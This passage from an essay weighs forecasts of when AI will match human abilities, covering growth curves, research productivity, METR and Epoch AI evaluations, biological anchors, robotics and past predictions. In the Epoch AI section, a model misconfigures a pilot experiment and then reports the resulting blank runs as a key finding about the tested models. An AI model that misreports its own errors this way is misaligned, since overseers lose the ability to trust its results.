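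Modis was right about the shape of the curve. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) found roughly logistic growth in nearly every country, and APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (July 2026) described much of the internet as probably near saturation. But Modis's estimate of the ceiling was off by 20 percentage points, even though he was forecasting a quantity that can't exceed 100%, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI.

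His forecast for transistors also proved too low. In 2012 he expected the number on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off by the late 2020s. The Intel chip he cited as evidence had 3.1 billion transistors, and by 2023 Apple was selling a single chip with 92 billion, about thirty times as many.

He has applied the same method to the whole of history. He collected 28 great milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. The two fitted about equally well, but the exponential predicted five more milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, says that none of the five appeared. That counts against the exponential only if we accept his judgement of what a milestone is, and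 someone could now reasonably add AI to the list. Modis also once suggested that recent milestones may seem closer together because people remember recent events better.

### An S-curve fitted to AI

The same disagreement has arisen over METR's time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a simple S-curve to 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. The best models that month had time horizons of about two hours at most, and the curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so time horizons would level off at about four hours. In the month the paper was published, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the estimate's wide range, at more than five hours, was above that ceiling.

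They also offer a better model, in which a time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The first passed its midpoint in November 2024, and they projected that the second would reach its midpoint in June 2026. This is Kurzweil's chain of S-curves with only two curves in it. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows a little as each curve flattens, and stops growing after the last one flattens. Progress therefore continues only if developers make another advance as important as reasoning.

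Until about July 2026, that model and METR's exponential gave nearly the same forecasts. METR's original series ended in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note, shortly before the two forecasts diverged. METR's November update, which uses different tasks, shows a doubling time of about 3.6 months and no sign of the plateau. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They showed that the data of early 2026 couldn't settle whether growth would plateau, but later evidence has so far favoured continued growth.

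### How economists measure the cost of ideas

A trend can also continue while the effort behind it keeps rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. The number of researchers here means research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers, or how many of them the money could have hired.

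In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth in the economy had fallen by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or by half about every 13 years. Moore's law held for over four decades only because the effort behind it grew 18-fold.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | Diminishing returns, β |
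|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7–11 | 4.5–7.2 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | Not calculated |

The last column measures how quickly research gets harder as a technology improves. If A is the level of the technology and S is the number of researchers, then

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S,

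where α is a constant. When β is zero, a fixed team can keep up exponential growth for ever. Chips have the lowest β in the table, although their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. It fell because companies expanded research so quickly and used up the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues think demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra effort worthwhile, while aircraft speed may be a field with a high β.

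The formula also implies that if research effort on chips had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold.

Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) cautions that economic output may miss the value of free online services, and that chips may be a poor guide to other fields because they are running into physical limits. The measure of research productivity also counts an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so research that adds the same absolute amount every year shows falling productivity. The decline is common but not universal. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, and by one measure cotton research improved throughout. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and other evidence and finds that improvements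 generally take more effort over time. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Bloom results, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. The history of chips supports that argument, as long as funding for research keeps growing.

### Whether AI research shows the same pattern

New ideas in AI are probably getting more expensive too. Ho and colleagues modelled better methods as cutting the computing needed for a given result at a steady rate between 2012 and 2023. Corporate investment in AI grew about 30-fold between 2013 and 2021. If all of that money had gone into research, research productivity would have fallen 30-fold in eight years, much faster than for chips. Much of it went elsewhere, so the true fall was smaller, but it is hard to doubt that productivity fell.

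As with chips, a steep fall may reflect rapid growth in effort more than the difficulty of the subject, so β is the better measure of difficulty. β is the inverse of r, which determines whether research feedback compounds. Davidson's range for r therefore implies a β between 0.3 and 2.5, with a middle value of 0.8. AI software would then have stronger diminishing returns than chips and weaker ones than the economy as a whole.

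With a β of 0.8, AI research needs growing inputs to maintain its pace. If methods were improving threefold a year and research effort stopped growing, methods would improve about 16-fold over the next ten years instead of 59,000-fold. To maintain the threefold pace, effort would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, and no field can expand its human staff that fast for long.

Unlike the fields in the table, AI can do some of the research that improves it. Corn doesn't do the work of breeding better varieties, and faster aircraft hardly helped engineers design the next ones. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that AI is already adding to the research effort there. So the Bloom results are a strong reason to expect each advance to take more research effort, but a weaker reason to expect AI progress to slow.

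### Finding a new path

In Second Thoughts, Newman answers worries about methods reaching their limits by pointing out that chipmakers have repeatedly found new ones. They have, but each new method cost more. About 25 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only three can now. The chipmakers' successes are therefore compatible with the trend that Bloom and colleagues found.

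The observer of 1969 could have given Newman's answer about aircraft. Propeller planes, too, had nearly stopped getting faster. In 1939 a German pilot set a speed record of 755 km/h for piston-engined aircraft, and thirty years later the record was only 777 km/h. By then aviation had found a new path in jets, which flew several times as fast, and rockets offered another. The rocket-powered X-15 had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Engineers knew how to go faster, but airlines had no use for such a plane at anything near its cost.

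An industry's record of finding ways around obstacles is good evidence that it has skill and money, but doesn't show that customers will want the next improvement enough to pay for it. Newman's other evidence, the scale of investment in AI, is more direct evidence of demand, but only while the investment lasts.

### What would make AI more like transistors, or more like aircraft

Demand is probably the most important difference between aircraft and chips. Cutting an Atlantic crossing from 16 hours to 7 was worth a great deal, but saving another 3½ hours was worth much less to most passengers, who still had to get to the airport. But people kept finding new uses for better chips. AI will resemble chips if more capable models keep opening up new kinds of work, and aircraft if most customers are satisfied with a cheap model that does what they already need. Modis expects computing in general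 to resemble aircraft. He thinks growth will end at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's ultimate forecast, mostly because people will stop wanting more, as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators.

Progress also depends on how much investment each step requires. Makers of chips and solar panels sell millions of units, learn from each batch and use the income to fund the next improvement. Manufacturers built only 20 Concordes, and a utility had to commit billions of dollars to a nuclear reactor years before it earned anything. AI has features of both. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and a company can copy a finished model almost for free. But the largest training runs are becoming fewer and more expensive. If each one has to earn back tens of billions of dollars before anyone will fund the next, AI will become more like nuclear power. Rules that change during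 construction would have a similar effect, particularly on data centres.

Physics is less likely to limit AI's abilities than it was to limit aircraft speed. No bird had ever flown at twice the speed of sound, but human brains already do everything that human-level AI would have to do, on about 20 watts. Physics therefore allows that level of ability, even if present methods can't reach it.

A plateau matters to Newman's forecast only if it comes below his target. By the late 1950s more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea, so planes had already replaced ocean liners when airliners stopped getting faster. AI could likewise reach the point of doing nearly everything people can before it levels off, if it is already close enough to that point.

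## How far today's AI is from the target

Nobody has measured how close AI is to doing nearly everything people can do, so the amount of past progress is weak evidence that it will get there within fifty years. Suppose AI advanced by 60 units between 1975 and 2025. If the target was 100 units away in 1975, 40 remain, and progress at two-thirds of the old pace would cover them by 2075. If the target was 1,000 units away in 1975, reaching it at the old pace would take almost 800 more years. Comparing AI in 1975 with AI in 2025 would not show which case is true.

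### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that early AI was on a path to the goal. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that everyday understanding depends on having a body and a great deal of practical know-how, which programmers can't write out as facts and rules. If so, a program that handles a table of blocks is not a small version of a program that understands the world.

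Forty years later, Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, described the mistake in general terms and credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming it. People who call an early success a "first step" assume that a last step exists and that more of the same will lead to it. Climbing a hill brings you nearer the sky, but that doesn't show that you will reach it by climbing further.

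Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. Today's fluent systems came from learning by example, not from extending SHRDLU. Newman's snapshots of 1975 and 2025 therefore show different methods rather than two stages of the same one, and the methods of 2025 might also fall short of science-fiction AI.

The usual reply is that AI has repeatedly gained abilities that critics had called out of reach. Some of the examples come from Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. An engineer at Bell Labs built a ping-pong robot in the 1980s, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, including every match against a beginner. Dreyfus had also stressed how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game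 to the program Mac Hack VI.

This record shows that people are bad at judging which abilities are out of AI's reach. It doesn't show that every ability is within reach, because the list contains only abilities that AI has since gained. The same poor judgment also makes predictions that an ability is near less trustworthy. An independent estimate of the distance to the target would help, and the obvious reference point is the human brain, the one system known to do everything the target requires.

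### Moravec's comparison of hardware

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took

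10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and they roughly did. A $1,600 graphics card from 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, and Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of the simpler operations that AI uses.

He had also expected computers of that power to make humanlike robots possible. The hardware arrived on time, but in 2022 no available program could do a person's job on an H100. From a brain's processing speed, we can learn something about how much computation it takes to run a human-level mind, but very little about how much it takes to find one, which for modern AI mostly means training.

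### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there, for a report in 2020 on when human-level AI would arrive. She used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computing it might take to train such an AI.

The lowest anchor treats training as equivalent to growing up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds).

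The highest estimate equates training with evolution, so it includes the operations of every nervous system that has ever existed. Nearly all of those nervous systems belonged to tiny worms called nematodes. If about 10²¹ worms are alive at any time and each performs 10⁴ operations a second, the total over a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) is 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

Most of Cotra's weight went to anchors between these extremes. They assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must learn from. The cost then depends on how long an example lasts:

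training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

Training takes relatively little compute if the network can learn from examples that last seconds, but millions of times as much if it has to carry out a plan for months before getting feedback on whether the plan worked. Another anchor is based on a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

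The combined estimate was centred on about 10³⁵ operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude more than were used to train GPT-3, and implied a date in the early 2050s. Grok 4 shows roughly where training runs stand on this scale.

| Anchor | Operations | Compared with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | Grok 4 used 500 times as much |
| Centre of the combined estimate | About 10³⁵ | 200 million times as much as Grok 4 |
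| All of evolution | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion times as much as Grok 4 |

### How the anchors have held up

GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twenty times as much training compute as the lifetime anchor. It could converse and pass exams, but it was not AGI, so the anchor was too low for the methods of the time. This is probably because AI learns much less from each example than people do. A person hears perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many.

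Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also rules out the version in which examples last seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. This inference is looser, because doing short tasks well doesn't show that an AI has received the amount of training the anchor requires, and no known training run has come near that amount unless we count improvements in methods.

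Those improvements matter a great deal, because Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020. She expected better methods to cut the computing needed by about 30% a year, but the real gain was about threefold a year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. Matching an old result on an easy task was a poor guide to progress in the most advanced systems. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

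Her model and Davidson's later version of it had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten gives the measured rate as 10.7-fold. The difference accounts for most of the error in the date:

- At 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, which runs from 2020 to about 2042. Cotra's date was later still because she expected growth in spending to slow.
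- At 10.7-fold a year, they take 11.7 years, which runs to about 2032.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as forecasters' current median. In 2022 she moved her own central date to 2040. In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030. In her November 2026 post on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional calculation, not a new central date, but it is much earlier than the 2050s.

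Crox corrected only the estimated rate of progress, so the new date does not measure how far AI still has to go. The 10³⁵ figure is still a weighted average of guesses that span more than seventeen orders of magnitude, and no later evidence has confirmed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method for this reason, and because he expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change in the kind of AI has occurred since 2020, and that progress has followed growth in computing power more smoothly than critics expected.

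Karnofsky argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* for a more modest use of the report, in which the anchors show which dates would be surprisingly early or late. The evolution anchor matters most here because evolution produced human intelligence using that much computing, so a developer who could match it might expect to succeed without clever ideas.

Even this may not be a true upper bound, and if it is, it still doesn't guarantee general intelligence by 2075. Jennifer Lin points out in a review of the report that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible AI designs that both contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently. Organisms also evolved in a planet-wide environment, and the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate one. And 3 × 10⁴¹ operations exceed even the most generous fifty-year estimate of available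 computing, unless better methods make up the difference.

### Work that needs judgement

We can also estimate the distance from what AI still can't do. It can now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more, and it has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Its remaining weaknesses are clearest in work that can't be checked against a correct answer.

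In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR added several tasks of this kind to their tests. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored as they might score a colleague's proposal. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. But according to Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, so reaching the bar apparently doesn't mean that METR would use the design.

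Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used a test called LMCA, which it had included in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument on criteria that include how central the attacked point is to the position, how much damage the argument does, and how much of it is "dead weight" (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026).

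A model rates the same arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Experts don't fully agree among themselves, so a perfect score isn't possible. Epoch AI reports that the test's creators put the practical ceiling at about 85.

AI lags on such work partly because of how developers train it. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell which answers are correct. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

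That explanation doesn't imply a permanent barrier. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* finds that models' scores correlate well with their general capabilities, which suggests that judgement improves along with them, though perhaps more slowly. It is hard to say how much more slowly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks and mostly estimated how long people would need for its new tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

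Weak judgement can also spoil work that AI could otherwise do. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks, even though it had solved software tasks that no earlier public model had. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's older, easily checked tasks. This fits the gap Naam found between test results and work inside AI companies.

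### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested AI on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by hand against the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to give the task to AI.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November test of six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

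The October failures show where the models lost points. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and started again. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

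Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since models may be earning the easier points first. Average scores can also mislead when an employer needs every requirement met. If a task has twenty requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability, it will complete the whole task less often than its average score suggests.

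| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all twenty |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern is general. A model can improve a great deal while still failing nearly every task, then pass most of them after a small further improvement. So AI could fail the employee standard completely and still be quite close to meeting it.

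The choice of tasks also makes the result look worse than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task that AI masters, the results will show only its failures, however much it improves.

A more troubling weakness is that AI learns little from its own experience. Epoch AI had agents play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and take notes between attempts, but they struggled to draw useful lessons. Even when Epoch AI gave them all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21 than they had with ten playthroughs and their own notes. Employees become valuable largely by learning how a particular workplace operates, so an AI that can't do this falls short of the target even if it does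 well on its first day. This may be the best current evidence for Dreyfus's view that AI lacks something that more progress of the same kind won't supply, though a single game can't settle the question.

### Robots

The target also includes physical work, where AI is clearly further behind. Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it was easier to give computers an adult's skill at checkers than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years. These skills are therefore highly optimised and feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

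Robots have nevertheless improved quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from November 2026, describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

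The second result is further from practical use but may be more important for forecasting. If models that learned mainly from text and images can control a body at all, some of the progress in mental work will carry over to physical work, so developers won't have to solve robotics from scratch.

Both figures are still far from what an employer needs. If 96% is the success rate for each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift makes 20 mistakes, and somebody has to stand by to correct them. A job with ten such steps that must all go right would succeed only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). To complete that job 99% of the time, the robot must get each step right 99.9% of the time, which means making one-fortieth as many errors. Software agents can often undo a mistake and try again, which a robot can't do after some mistakes, such as breaking a windscreen.

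A production line is also an unusually easy place for a robot to work, because engineers control the lighting and know which parts will arrive. A robot plumber would face a different kitchen each time, and the leak might be hidden behind a cupboard.

A lack of data is the main reason robots lag. People had already written trillions of words before anyone thought of training AI on them, but nobody had recorded the forces and finger positions involved in folding laundry. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years, to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manipulation, one of the largest such collections at the time.

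Developers can supplement these recordings with video of people and with simulation. But video doesn't show how hard a hand is gripping, and simulators are poor at modelling cloth, cables and anything sticky. The shortage could end quickly once robots are useful enough to sell in large numbers. A million robots working 2,000 hours a year each would record two billion hours annually, more than twice the time a person would need to read all of Llama's training text. Until robots are that useful, companies must pay people to operate them by hand.

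Robots also need better bodies. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and repairs itself, while robot hands wear out and sense much less. Even with a perfect control program, factories would still have to build the machines. Newman's judgement that AI is nearer its finish line than its starting line is therefore fairly convincing for mental work but much less so for his second pillar, unless very capable AI itself solves the remaining problems in robotics.

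### Room above human level

Newman's target doesn't require superintelligence. But his third pillar requires AI to speed up science and industry, and how much AI can speed them up depends partly on how far intelligence can exceed ours.

There are good reasons to think the human brain isn't close to the limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, and signals in an optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast. A baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the brain's size. The brain also has to run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use a gigawatt. A developer that has trained one skilled AI can run thousands of copies of it, whereas every human expert has to spend decades learning.

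Games show that human champions can be far from the best possible play. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 700 points higher than any person has ever been. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Games are a favourable case, though, because a program can play millions of them inside a computer and the rules leave nothing out. In most of science, a researcher has to wait for the world. If thinking takes a share p of a project's time and AI does the thinking s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

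1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in human trials. Even if infinitely fast thinking cut the other five years to zero, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast. The trials would still take seven years, because cells divide and patients recover at the same pace however intelligent the researchers are.

That calculation assumes the experiments stay the same, but a better scientist would choose different ones. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many successful drugs, even if each still took seven years. Intelligence can substitute for experiments to some extent, but people disagree about how much.

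AI research itself offers some evidence, since researchers there need computing for experiments. Economists often describe such a bottleneck with the formula

research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is labour and E is computing for experiments, both measured relative to their present levels. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. With E fixed at 1, research can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level, however much labour AI adds. The ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when it is −½, and 16 when it is −¼. As ρ approaches zero the ceiling disappears, and the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used.

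Cotra estimates that AI has made Anthropic's methods improve two to three times as fast, which is already at or above the lowest of these ceilings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that starts to matter somewhat later, which he had always found more plausible. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

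Some limits come from unpredictability, which neither more thought nor more experiments can remove. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only ten doublings, or twenty days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that chance also dominates much of human affairs, so people already do nearly as well as possible in areas such as political forecasting.

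People can sometimes control a system they can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting when someone will open a window. An AI that reacted quickly and kept many options open could achieve a lot even if it predicted the world no better than we do.

People work under all of these limits, so the limits can't prevent AI from doing nearly everything people can do. But they could hold back the new materials and cheap manufacturing of Newman's third pillar, which depend on furnaces, test rigs and factories as much as on ideas.

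## How earlier forecasts turned out and what forecasters expect now

Most predictions of when AI will reach science-fiction levels rest on judgement, because nobody has measured how much further it has to go. Researchers have been making such predictions since 1950, and the dates given in a few of the long-range ones have now passed.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

Alan Turing made the best-known fifty-year forecast about AI in 1950, and he stated it precisely enough to check. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions.

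He was right about the hardware, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of memory. But programs still couldn't hold a conversation. After five minutes, judges in that year's Loebner contest correctly identified whether they were talking to a person or a program about nine times in ten.

On a generous reading, the forecast came true in 2014. A program called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and ignorance. Ten of 30 judges took it for a person, so only 67% were right. On a stricter reading, the forecast came true in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, in which judges were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time. Turing's date was 14 or 25 years too early, depending on the reading.

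He was much further off on storage. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also met the 70% standard in that experiment. Its 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times his figure.

Turing expected a harder version of the game, with no questions barred, to take much longer. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance at it.

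### Simon, Minsky and Good

The most famous early predictions had deadlines much shorter than fifty years. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years.

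Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and found that people often exaggerate the hype in them. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This defence is only partly convincing, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, if the machine is more useful elsewhere. Simon did write that the machines would be capable of the work by 1980, and they weren't.

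Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A 1970 article in *Life* attributed a more extreme prediction to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article is unreliable in other ways too. It calls Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could roam the Moon for months.

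I. J. Good revised his forecasts in public. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he had moved that date back sixteen years, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of their colleagues were more careful. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

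### A survey whose fifty years are over

A 1972 survey allows a direct test of fifty-year forecasts. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

The fifty years ended in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but nobody had built AGI, so nearly three-fifths of the respondents had expected it too early. The survey doesn't show how badly they misjudged it, because nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. Someone who thought AGI by 2022 was slightly more likely than not could have given the same answer as someone who was certain of it.

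### Whether AI has always been hyped

Muehlhauser reviewed several histories of the field and found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. He was testing the conclusion many people draw from this history, that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and that today's forecasts should be trusted less.

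The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, rule-based programs like MYCIN. Some made money. One that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The end of the boom disappointed investors in business software but tested few forecasts of human-level AI.

So before the present boom, the field had one major burst of over-optimism about human-level AI, not a series of false alarms. Muehlhauser adds that the surviving individual forecasts are not very diverse. About 70% come from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Even a single failure is worrying, though, because the people who got it wrong knew more about AI than anyone else. Muehlhauser isn't sure he would have done better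 at the time, although he guesses Dreyfus would have persuaded him.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts can also expect too little progress. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

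Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in that direction. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
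| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, asked in December 2024) | 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. An earlier tournament had shown the same order. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

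He also explains his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He didn't appreciate that when a score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, a gain from 2% to 4% may later be followed by one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Cotra had to revise a forecast after only seven weeks. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. That was already a little above the long-run trend. METR then estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March she raised her guess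 to more than 100 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR later estimated, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 96 hours by the end of December, close to her revised guess, although the 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain.

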